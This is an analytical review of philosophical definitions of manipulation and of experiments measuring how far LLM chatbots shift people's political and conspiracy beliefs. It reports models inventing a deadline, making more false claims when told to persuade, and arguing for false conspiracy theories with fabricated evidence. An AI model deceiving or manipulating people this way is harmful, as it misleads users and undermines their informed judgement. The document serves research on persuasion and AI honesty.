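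However, the indifference account seems to count too much as manipulation. Job candidates dress up because it works, not because the suit gives the employer a reason to hire them, yet Klenk agrees that this does not look like manipulation. Persuasion experiments raise a harder case. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade with information because that strategy had worked best before. On a strict reading, the account would make those conversations manipulative even where the model gave only relevant and accurate facts. Klenk acknowledges a related risk that generative AI might be manipulative by definition, which would make the term useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

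### What people would think if they knew more

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, differs from all these accounts by judging influence by its effects on beliefs and choices. A message is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to their choices. Under these conditions, people have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and have had enough time to think.

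For a belief that people can express as a probability, the test is simple:

deceptive if |belief after − informed belief| > |belief before − informed belief|

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 40% chance that a charge for entering the city centre would cut traffic, but would say 60% if she had seen all the evidence. A message that moves her to 55% brings her closer to her informed belief. One that moves her to 30% takes her further away, and so does one that moves her to 85%, which overshoots and leaves her 25 points away instead of 20. Because the definition is about what a message tends to do, a researcher would need to average the effect over many people. Choices have no such scale, so Tarsney uses a ranking. A message is manipulative if it tends to make people choose an option that, from the informed standpoint, they would consider worse than the one they would otherwise have chosen.

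The conditions are only "semi-ideal" because they assume that people have seen the evidence, but not that they draw the right conclusions from it. Tarsney wants a standard that researchers could approximate with real people and that does not allow AI systems to deceive us for our own good. If the standard were the belief that best fits the evidence, a system that hides evidence of vaccine side effects because people would overreact to it might pass. It fails Tarsney's test if people really would overreact after seeing all the evidence and taking their time.

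Tarsney rejects the process view on practical grounds. An AI adviser so trustworthy that people simply do what it recommends may bypass their deliberation, but they don't need protection from it if they would endorse the results. A system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous regardless of its internal workings.

This may no longer be an account of manipulation. Tom's chatbot invented a midnight deadline to get his support for the same charge. If Tom would have supported the charge after a week with the evidence, the lie brought him closer to his informed choice. On Tarsney's definition, it was therefore not manipulative with respect to that choice, though it was still deceptive about the deadline. The definition gives similar results for Tonya and Othello. These are the cases that make people think process matters. Tarsney's proposal is perhaps better understood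 as a way to identify the influence we have most reason to fear than as an account of what people mean by "manipulation".

### Can a language model intend to manipulate?

On Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation involves an attempt. On Mills's, the manipulator knows that the arguments are bad, and on Renzo's, the manipulator interferes intentionally. People disagree about whether a language model can attempt, know or intend anything. Tarsney notes that even if everyone agreed that it could, it would be hard to establish what a model intended on a particular occasion.

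Often a human's intention can take the place of the model's. When a fraudster has a model write phishing emails, the fraudster is the manipulator and the model is a tool. But sometimes no human intended the manipulation. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of automated A/B testing, in which software shows two versions of a web page to random visitors and then keeps whichever works better. A designer who only wanted a good page may end up with one that exploits its visitors. Tom's chatbot could be a similar case, because the researchers told it to persuade him but did not tell it to lie.

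Human manipulators don't always intend to manipulate either. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want a certain result and be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who gives lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem meant to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan isn't consciously trying to do this. These examples, both from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that it was doubtful whether manipulation strictly requires intent even before anyone applied that requirement to machines.

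Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, drop the requirement of intention. They call a system's communication manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system because the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person was under pressure from a penalty the system would impose for not complying. "Benefit" here can mean a better score on the objective its designers trained it to pursue. The benefit condition partly replaces intention by separating manipulation that training rewards from mere error, such as a false statement that happens to mislead someone.

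The benefit condition is easy to apply to a system with one known objective, such as maximising sales, but harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that a researcher has asked to argue for a traffic charge. Changing Tom's mind fulfils the instruction, but it is unclear whether this improves the model's score on any objective. Kenton and colleagues would also accept an objective inferred from the system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney replies that this brings back most of the difficulty of working out an AI system's goals.

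Klenk judges manipulation by the function of the method rather than the manipulator's intention. A recommender system's "watch next" button, for example, may have the function of keeping people watching. If its function is not to reveal reasons for watching, it is manipulative whether or not anyone meant it to be. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk focuses instead on the person influenced, whose behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. On this view, Othello's belief would have been just as much a product of manipulation if Iago had been a robot. The speaker's mind is therefore irrelevant, but applying the view requires deciding which ways of influencing people are unjust, which no experiment can do.

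Some philosophers would rather adjust the concept of manipulation to fit machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pepp and colleagues suggest that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense than people do, while Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* shows why deleting intention from the definition is not enough. In its example, someone triggers a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive the early days of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him. The article therefore looks for a revised definition that still doesn't require intention, but that includes manipulative algorithms and excludes cases like Daniel's.

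The dispute is less of an obstacle for experiments like those in the previous section, because a researcher has told the model what to achieve and so there is a human aim. Baron's description fits anyone who deploys such a system without caring how it gets results. Kenton and colleagues' condition could also be applied if we substitute the instruction for the training objective. The dispute is a much greater obstacle when a chatbot starts to flatter or frighten its users and nobody has asked it to persuade them of anything.

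### An accurate warning that frightens people

A smoker who already knows that smoking causes lung cancer might quit after a health ministry shows her an accurate photograph of a diseased lung. She would learn nothing new from it, but would quit because it disgusted and frightened her. The philosopher Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby used graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking to argue that influence can be non-rational without being obviously manipulative.

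The photograph is manipulative if any non-rational influence counts as bypassing reason, because disgust, rather than a new fact, influenced the smoker. If bypassing reason means preventing her from thinking at all, the photograph is not manipulative.

On the trickery account, whether the photograph manipulates her depends on whether her fear fits the danger. It probably does, because smoking is very dangerous. But if the photograph showed a rare condition and led her to believe that most smokers develop it, the ministry would have given her a false belief with a genuine picture. Even then, Barnhill could be more lenient, because quitting is good for the smoker.

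The pressure account gives no reason to call the warning wrong, because the ministry does not penalise anyone for ignoring the photograph, and cancer is not a penalty that it imposes. The influence is also not hidden in any ordinary sense, since the smoker can see the picture and guess why it is there. Someone could still object that she does not realise how strongly disgust affects her decisions, so the answer again depends on what has to be hidden.

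On Klenk's account, whether the photograph is manipulative depends on why the ministry picked it. If officials thought that smokers knew the risk only as a statistic and that the picture would help them grasp it, they were trying to reveal a reason. If they instead tested forty pictures and printed the one that made the most people quit, without caring why it worked, the same photograph would be manipulative.

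The result of Tarsney's test depends on what the smoker would choose after seeing all the evidence and thinking it over. If she would choose to quit, the photograph moved her towards her informed choice. If she would decide that the pleasure is worth the risk, and the photograph frightened her into quitting, it moved her away from that choice. The test is about what a message tends to do, so to apply it the ministry would have to know which kind of smoker is more common.

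Kenton and colleagues accept that their broad definition includes images of this kind, at least when they come from an AI system that benefits from the response, and that it could include jokes and stories with plot twists. They would still rather know about every such case, even the beneficial ones, and decide afterwards which to prevent. Klenk objects that such a broad definition obscures what manipulation is and burdens designers with too many requirements. Kenton and colleagues' approach seems reasonable for a first safety check, but it is a drawback in an experiment meant to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, because experimenters whose definition includes a truthful health warning will find manipulation almost everywhere.

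The accounts disagree here, even though nobody disputes the facts about the photograph, because each focuses on a different factor: the picture's accuracy, the smoker's thinking, the officials' motives, or the decision she would have reached with more information. An experimenter who varied only one of these factors could change whether the photograph counts as manipulation on one account without changing the result on the others.

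### From definitions to observations

None of the philosophers wrote instructions for an experiment. Klenk and Tarsney do suggest the tests listed in their rows, but the other tests in the right-hand column are inferences from the philosophers' definitions.

| Account | What an experimenter would have to observe | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or distorting reason | The target's reasoning: whether the reasons on offer explain the change | Weaken the reasons, keep everything else the same, and see whether the change shrinks |
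| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | The content of the message and the mental states it produces; on some versions, also what the speaker believes | Check what the message states, implies and omits, then ask people what they now believe and feel |
| Trickery against self-interest (Barnhill) | The same, plus whether the result tends to be bad for the target | Add a measure of how people fare afterwards |
| Pressure | The content of the message: any cost that the speaker attaches to refusing; and whether the target gave in because of it | Remove the cost and see whether people still comply |
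| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | The target's awareness, including what they could easily have noticed | Ask people what influenced them and compare their answers with what did |
| Indifference (Klenk) | The speaker's aim or the method's function | Compare the message with one produced in order to reveal reasons |
| Informed endorsement (Tarsney) | What the target would endorse with fuller information | Measure opinions before the message, after it, and again after study of the evidence |
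| Broad definition (Kenton and colleagues) | Bypassed reasoning, a faulty mental state or pressure, plus a benefit to the system | Combine the tests for those three causes and check the system's objective |

Researchers who count manipulative cues, such as those listed by El-Sayed and colleagues, work from transcripts. Transcripts do not show whether a frightened reader had good reason to be frightened, or why the speaker chose those words.

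The comparison in the indifference row is much easier to make with a language model than with a person. A researcher can stop a conversation at any point and have the same model write the next message twice, once with instructions to persuade and once with instructions to give the listener the relevant reasons. Klenk suggests that a difference between the actual message and one that would have revealed reasons could be a sign of indifference. This would help because, on a strict reading of the account, good arguments count as manipulative along with bad ones. Told to reveal reasons, Maya's chatbot would probably still mention the traffic figures, while Tom's would have no reason to invent a deadline. But two messages can also differ because one is shorter or leaves out the opposing arguments, so somebody has to set a threshold for which differences matter.

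Awareness is hard to measure. People may fail to mention an influence because they didn't notice it or because they think it unimportant, and asking about it may make them notice it. The definition also covers what they could easily have noticed, and a single question after the conversation would not establish that.

Tarsney's third measurement takes the most time because participants would have to study a question thoroughly. Tarsney estimates that testing even one model this way would take thousands of person-hours, which is not realistic on a large scale. Researchers can reduce the time by choosing narrow questions with little evidence to read, or by replacing the well-informed person with a calculation of what an ideally rational listener would conclude. The calculation is a different standard, however, because Tarsney deliberately allows the well-informed person to reason badly.

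The accounts also differ on whether manipulation has to succeed. Noggle held in 1996 that the attempt was enough, whereas Susser and colleagues require the hidden influence to work, and Kenton and colleagues require a response. Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline in a hundred conversations and nobody changes their mind. It has manipulated no one on Susser and colleagues' view, but it has acted manipulatively a hundred times on Noggle's, provided that a chatbot can attempt anything.

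## Why the size of a shift does not show what caused it

Suppose Maya and Tom both shift their opinions by 15 points, Maya after hearing an accurate traffic figure and Tom after hearing an invented deadline. Even a large experiment with a good control group can't reveal such differences, because an average effect combines every way a message can work, and many different mixtures can produce the same total.

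### One total, many mixtures

Suppose a conversation can change a rating either through the evidence it supplies or through something else, such as pressure, flattery or the sheer length of the messages. Then:

average effect = average shift from evidence + average shift from everything else

Comparing the treated group with the control group measures only the total shift in opinion. If that shift is 10 points, evidence may have contributed all 10. Evidence may also have added 3 points and pressure 7, or evidence may have added 13 while a pushy tone reduced the shift by 3. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not show how much each factor contributed. In statistical terms, random assignment identifies the average effect but not the contribution of each factor.

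Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared a generic message with messages an LLM had customised to the reader and with exchanges meant to make people think harder about the issue. Customisation and hard thinking should persuade in different ways, but all the versions persuaded about equally well. Different processes may have happened to produce the same amount of change, or neither refinement may have added anything to the effect of a generic message, and the scores cannot show which.

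### How far evidence should move someone

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a rational person revises a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose Maya again puts the chance that the charge would cut traffic at 40%, so her odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. She then learns something that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds should double to 4 to 3, which is a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. The evidence therefore warrants a shift of about 17 points.

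Tom also starts at 40%, and he moves to 45% because the chatbot tells him that the consultation closes at midnight. The council would be just as likely to close it then whether or not the charge would cut traffic, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and Tom should have stayed at 40%. None of his shift is warranted, but a researcher who ranked the two conversations by the size of the shift would be more worried about Maya's, which is more than three times as large.

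A small shift doesn't show good judgement either. Someone who heard Maya's evidence and moved by only 5 points would have moved 12 points too little. The warranted shift also depends on where a person starts. The same evidence should raise one person from 5% to just under 10%, and another from 90% to about 95%. An experiment can therefore report a smaller average shift just because its participants were already fairly sure.

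The rule applies to claims that are true or false. Agreement with a policy also depends on what a person values, and no formula determines how many points someone's support should rise when they learn that a charge cuts traffic by a fifth.

Sound evidence can also produce an average effect of zero because people have different values. Suppose a chatbot accurately tells people that the charge would raise £40 million a year for the council. Those who want better buses might go from 50 to 62, while those who think the council wastes its money might go from 50 to 38. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is zero, even though everyone learned something relevant and responded sensibly. The effects of manipulation could cancel out in the same way, if a scare story frightened half the audience into agreement and annoyed the other half into opposition.

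### Measuring the step in between

Researchers can look for the cause of a shift by measuring a possible mediator, which is something that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The number of facts the model offered is one example. But even if an instruction to use facts increases both the number of facts and the shift in opinion, the facts may not have caused the larger shift.

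*Testing Mechanisms* (2024) explains that, in social science generally, randomly assigning the treatment does not randomly assign the mediator. A model told to use facts may also write longer and more confident messages and ask fewer questions, and any of these changes might persuade people. Participants also affect the mediator, in this case the number of facts they hear. A curious person asks more questions, so hears more facts, and may also be more willing to change their mind. Facts and opinion change would then be correlated even if the facts had no effect.

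Potential outcomes make the problem exact. Let M(1) be the number of claims that a participant would hear from a model told to use facts, and M(0) the number they would hear from a model without that instruction. Let Y(t, m) be their final rating under instruction t after m claims. The effect of the instruction then splits into two parts:

effect = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

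The first bracket is the part of the effect that works through the number of claims, and the second is the rest of the instruction's effect. Both contain Y(1, M(0)), the rating a person would give if the model had the instruction to use facts but made as many claims as it would have made without it. Researchers cannot observe this rating for anyone whose number of claims the instruction changes, so they have to assume that, among people with the same instruction and recorded characteristics, the number of claims is effectively random. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) calls the assumptions behind such analyses unverifiable and often unjustified in practice. It recommends a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how wrong an assumption would have to be before the conclusion changed.

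*Testing Mechanisms* suggests asking the easier question of whether the mediator could account for the whole effect. If an instruction to use facts changed opinions even among people who would have seen the same number of facts without it, something besides the number must have mattered. This kind of test can refute the claim that the mediator explains the whole effect, but can't prove it.

### The *Levers* experiments

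Persuasion by large numbers of factual claims is a good test case for this argument because a very large study points to one mediator. In the *Levers* experiments, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers randomly varied the model, its additional training, whether it received personal information about the participant, and which of eight instructions it followed.

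One instruction to the model was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to present plenty of facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, draw out the listener's views before arguing, show that other people agreed, or imitate parliamentary debate. The last instruction described all these strategies and let the model choose.

The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for simply being told to persuade. The next-best strategy beat that basic instruction by only 1.37 points, while appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views both did worse than the basic instruction. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a shift 1.59 points larger.

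A form of training aimed directly at persuasion had a larger effect on open-source models. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. During each conversation, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points.

To find out what the successful conversations had in common, the researchers had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim, 466,769 in total. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers did the same work on 198 messages, and their results correlated with the automated ones at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. However, all 198 messages came from one 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check does not directly cover the newer models,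 whose claims turned out to be less accurate.

Instructions that produced more claims also produced larger shifts in opinion. The correlation was 0.76, with a wide interval of 0.05 to 0.99, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all randomly assigned conditions, and for 75% among models their developers had already trained for conversation.

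The link between the number of claims and persuasion is strong and appears in several parts of the study, but the number of claims is a mediator. For example, the reward model increased the number of claims in the open-source models by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, this would account for about a third of a point, yet persuasion rose by 2.32 points. Each claim may persuade more when a model makes few of them. If not, most of the gain came from something else about the chosen replies, possibly better evidence, clearer writing or more skilful flattery.

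Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of choosing the most persuasive option for every setting. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of features predicted the largest effect. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and moved people who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points. They contained 22.1 claims each, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

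Multiplying these figures gives roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, where there is usually about one, and more than fifteen accurate claims instead of fewer than five. Participants in the most persuasive conversations therefore received much more good evidence and much more false information, and the 15.9 points could be due to either.

Accuracy also fell in other cases where persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They acknowledge that the false claims may have caused some of the extra persuasion or may only have been a byproduct of making more claims.

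The researchers found some evidence that false claims are a byproduct. In one condition they told a large open-source model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts (the estimate was 0.73 points lower, which could be chance). But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to show much about the effect of lying. Across all conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. This is evidence against the idea that lies are especially persuasive, but it does not show that they persuade less than the truth.

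### Taking the facts away

An experimenter can set a mediator instead of measuring it, for example by forbidding a model to use facts. If the persuasion comes from facts, the model should then be much less persuasive.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion on voters in a series of experiments in 2025. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. The researchers instructed the model to be respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the person's political preferences. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely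 Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that the model lost more than half of its persuasive effect when the researchers stopped it from using facts. Lin and colleagues also sorted the models' messages into 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying factual information was one of the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. Removing facts provides better evidence than the analysis of strategies, because in that analysis the model's choice of strategy could depend on the voter, and receptive voters may have drawn out more facts.

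The result was more extreme for conspiracy theories. In *Just the facts*, Costello and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to talk 1,297 people out of their conspiracy beliefs. The researchers varied the conversation in eight ways. They told some participants that the AI wanted to change their minds and asked others to debate it. In other versions, the AI gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade, or kept its explanations short. Beliefs still fell in all these versions. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting any evidence against the conspiracy theory.

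The experiment averaged about 160 people per version, so it could have missed a small effect of fact-free persuasion. Even so, the contrast with the voters makes sense. Whether a government staged an event is a question of fact, and someone who gets no new facts has little reason to change their answer. Support for a candidate also depends on values and on liking the person, so there are more ways to change it without facts.

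Earlier, this report suggested a test for the account on which manipulation bypasses reason: weaken the reasons and see whether opinions change less. Removing facts comes close to that test. Opinions did change less, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that chatbots persuade mainly by charm or by wearing people down.

However, the design has two weaknesses. The first is that removing facts from a conversation also changes it in other ways. A model that isn't allowed to cite facts will probably be vaguer and worse at answering specific objections, and it may seem evasive to a person who asks for proof. These changes, rather than the missing facts themselves, could account for some of the lost persuasion.

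The other weakness is that subtracting the effect without facts from the effect with them does not necessarily isolate the contribution of facts. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) analyses the same subtraction in surveys where people judge profiles, such as descriptions of candidates, with and without a particular piece of information. Without strong assumptions, the difference combines the effect that runs through the mediator with any interaction between the mediator and the rest of the treatment.

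Suppose a chatbot's polite messages with facts move people by 10 points, while polite messages without facts and rude messages with facts each move them by 3. Removing either the facts or the politeness reduces the effect by 7 points. Most of the effect therefore depends on having both, and it can't be divided into a share caused by facts and a share caused by politeness. The 7-point drop from removing facts doesn't show that they produce 70% of the effect, because the same reasoning would attribute another 70% to politeness.

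Telling an AI to leave out facts removes both evidence and the appearance of evidence. A message with a dozen statistics looks authoritative even to a reader who takes none of them in. Removing the statistics should therefore make the message less persuasive, whether readers were responding to the evidence or to the appearance of authority.

### Evidence or volume

Researchers agree that factual claims matter, but can disagree about why. One explanation is that people respond to the content of the claims, and AI persuades because it knows a lot and can find the evidence that bears on a particular person's doubts. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Costello as finding "cause for optimism" in people's willingness to change their beliefs when they see good arguments. The other explanation is that much of the effect comes from the number of claims. People may treat a long list of claims as a sign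 that the speaker knows the subject, or the claims may arrive faster than anyone can check them.

*Just the facts* mostly supports the first reading. If volume were essential, shortening the AI's explanations should have weakened its effect, but it did not noticeably do so. People who tended to think open-mindedly changed their beliefs more, whereas one might expect careful thinkers to be the hardest to impress with a long list. Participants who felt persuaded also mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach, but this is weaker evidence because people like to think they respond to reasons and may not know what moved them. In the study's mediation analysis, reasoning was the only tactic that accounted for belief change, but the problem with mediators applies here too.

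Whether people think they are hearing from an AI or a human seems to matter little. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no evidence that presenting the AI as a human expert made it less effective, and attributes its success to the facts rather than to any special trust in machines. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for policies by 9.74 points on average. Labels naming the author as an AI or a human changed what almost everyone believed about the source but had no detectable effect on persuasion. These results make it unlikely that people simply defer to AI as an authority, but they do not rule out that people defer to anyone who produces a long list of facts.

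People's beliefs about a speaker's motives affect how persuasive the speaker is. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the chatbot's persuasive instructions, its effect fell by half, even though it made a median of seven checkable claims per conversation, so the persuasive effect of claims is evidently not fixed.

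Both readings can explain this. A rational listener who learns that a chatbot would have argued for the policy whatever the facts should give its selection of facts less weight. In Bayes' rule, favourable claims become nearly as likely if the policy is bad as if it is good, so the ratio of these two probabilities moves towards 1. But a listener impressed only by the chatbot's apparent expertise would also be less impressed after learning that it had been instructed to argue for the policy.

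The argument that people respond to the volume of claims rests largely on findings about accuracy. If people were weighing evidence, we might expect true claims to persuade better than false ones. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, however, the total number of claims was the better predictor of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate claims were. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summarizes the research by calling AIs "equally persuasive" whether they tell the truth or lie.

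But a person can reason well and still fail to spot a false claim. In the *Levers* conversations 81% of the claims were accurate, so a participant who could not look anything up and took each plausible claim as probably true would have been right about four times out of five. If one of those claims was made up, the participant reasoned well from bad information. The model may still have manipulated them under the trickery account, because it gave them a false belief, but probably not under the account that requires bypassing reason. The equal persuasiveness of true and false claims therefore shows that people lack the means to check them, which is consistent with either reading.

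Trusting a long list of arguments can even be sensible. Suppose that people with a strong case produce such a list 60% of the time, and people with a weak case 30% of the time. Because a strong case makes a long list twice as likely, a listener who is 40% confident that the speaker's case is strong should move to 57% on hearing one, without considering the content. But an LLM can produce a long list for either side of almost any question, so the length of its list is no evidence, and the listener should stay at 40%. A habit that works well with human speakers could therefore mislead people when they use a chatbot, even if no one has been careless.

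Earlier research suggests that opinions people form without much thought fade sooner. If the AI's fast, long messages had worked only by leaving people no time to object, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. But in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This is only slight evidence against that explanation, because so little of either effect remained that both percentages are very uncertain.

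Larger effects on unfamiliar subjects do not settle the dispute either. Scientific American reports that the largest shift in Lin and colleagues' experiments occurred when about 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelics. People probably knew less about it than about Harris and Trump. New evidence should count for more when people have little to begin with, but people who know little are also less able to recognise a weak argument.

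### Observations that would separate the readings

An experiment could distinguish between the readings by varying the quality, number and speed of the claims independently. This is practical with models because a researcher can fix the text of the claims in advance and let the model write only the sentences around them. The table lists some comparisons that should give different results under the different readings. It splits the volume reading into two versions, one based on the long list as a cue and the other on the speed of the claims.

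| Comparison | People respond to evidence | A long list works as a cue | Claims outrun checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten relevant claims, or five relevant and five accurate but irrelevant ones | The ten relevant claims persuade more | Both persuade about equally | Little difference if the claims come fast |
| The same weak claims, delivered fast or slowly | They do little at either speed | They persuade at either speed | They persuade only when fast |
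| The same strong claims, with or without a demonstration that the model can write as long a list for the other side | Most of the effect survives | The benefit of a long list disappears | Little change |

Researchers would need other people to rate the relevance and strength of the claims beforehand. Those raters should have time to check the claims, or they might mistake a fast and misleading claim for a strong one.

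Existing experiments have changed several of these things together. Slowing the AI in the contest with the debaters did this, so its loss of persuasiveness fits every column. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to changing only one. Requiring the AI to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, while the number of claims it made hardly changed. However, some of that loss arose because the AI refused to argue for the theories.

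Repetition would make a sharper test, because Bayes' rule gives a definite prediction. Suppose two people each put 40% on the claim that a traffic charge would work. The first hears five independent findings, each twice as likely if the claim is true, so their odds should double five times, to about 96%. The second hears one such finding in five different wordings, say as a percentage, a number of cars, a newspaper report, an official's summary and a comparison with the year before. An automated counter might well record five checkable claims, but the second person has received only one piece of evidence and should stop at 57%. If both people reached the same probability, the number of claims would have moved them rather than the evidence.

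## Experiments that compare arguing for true and for false claims

Testing whether people respond to evidence or to volume requires someone to grade the evidence first, which is slow work. Several research groups have graded only the conclusion instead. They choose questions whose answers they know, have a chatbot argue for the true answer in some conversations and for a false one in others, and compare how far people move. The *truth advantage* is the extra persuasive success, if any, of arguing for a true claim rather than a false one:

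truth advantage = average shift towards true claims − average shift towards false claims

### Why the truth should be easier to argue

If good reasons change people's minds, and true claims usually have better reasons behind them, true claims should be easier to argue for. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, unlike rhetoric or violence, it helps the good side more than the bad side in ideal conditions.

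Suppose a study of a traffic charge comes out favourable 60% of the time if such charges work and 30% of the time if they don't. Maya starts out 40% confident that they work. By Bayes' rule, a favourable result should raise her confidence to 57%, and an unfavourable one should lower it to 28%. If they work, she will end up at 45% on average, and if they don't, at 36%. A single study can mislead her, but on average the evidence moves her towards the truth. If arguments for true claims persuaded people no more than arguments for false ones, that would therefore suggest that something other than the quality of the reasons was affecting their beliefs.

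However, the calculation assumes that Maya hears about the study whatever its result. A chatbot arguing for one side chooses what to tell her, and it may also lie. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* gives reasons why arguing for a false claim could be harder or easier than arguing for a true one. Someone defending a false position may have to hide or explain away contradictions, which listeners could notice. But they can also shape a misleading argument however it suits them, because it doesn't have to fit the facts as a true claim does.

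### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues report four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, because committed believers and sceptics differ in too many other ways to compare. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory almost always meant arguing for a false claim.

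The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed the safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence for either side in every experiment except the third.

| Model | Shift when arguing for the theory (points) | Shift when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
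|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about equally persuasive on either side. The 95% confidence intervals are consistent with an advantage for the true side of at most about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. Among the newer models, Gemini was more persuasive when arguing against the theories, while Claude and Grok were somewhat more persuasive when arguing for them. Lying more did not obviously help. When arguing for a theory, Gemini told the most falsehoods of these three models and changed people's beliefs the least.

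In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it, a difference that doesn't appear in the averages. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But part of the difference may be due to the scale, since the average participant started at 55 and more people could fall by 40 points than rise by 40.

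Participants also gave higher ratings to the chatbot that misled them. In the first experiment they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They also said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and they came away trusting AI slightly more. (The paper reports the opposite pattern in ratings for all four experiments pooled, which conflicts with its separate results and may be an error.) Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the ratings may reflect a preference for the chatbot that agreed with them rather than a liking for falsehood, but either way they are not evidence that a chatbot was honest.

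GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of those conversations and refused outright in 15.6%, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Comparing conversations by the instruction given therefore shows a very large advantage for truth, but this advantage comes from what the model was willing to say, so it is not evidence of how well people reason.

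### What changed when the model had to be accurate

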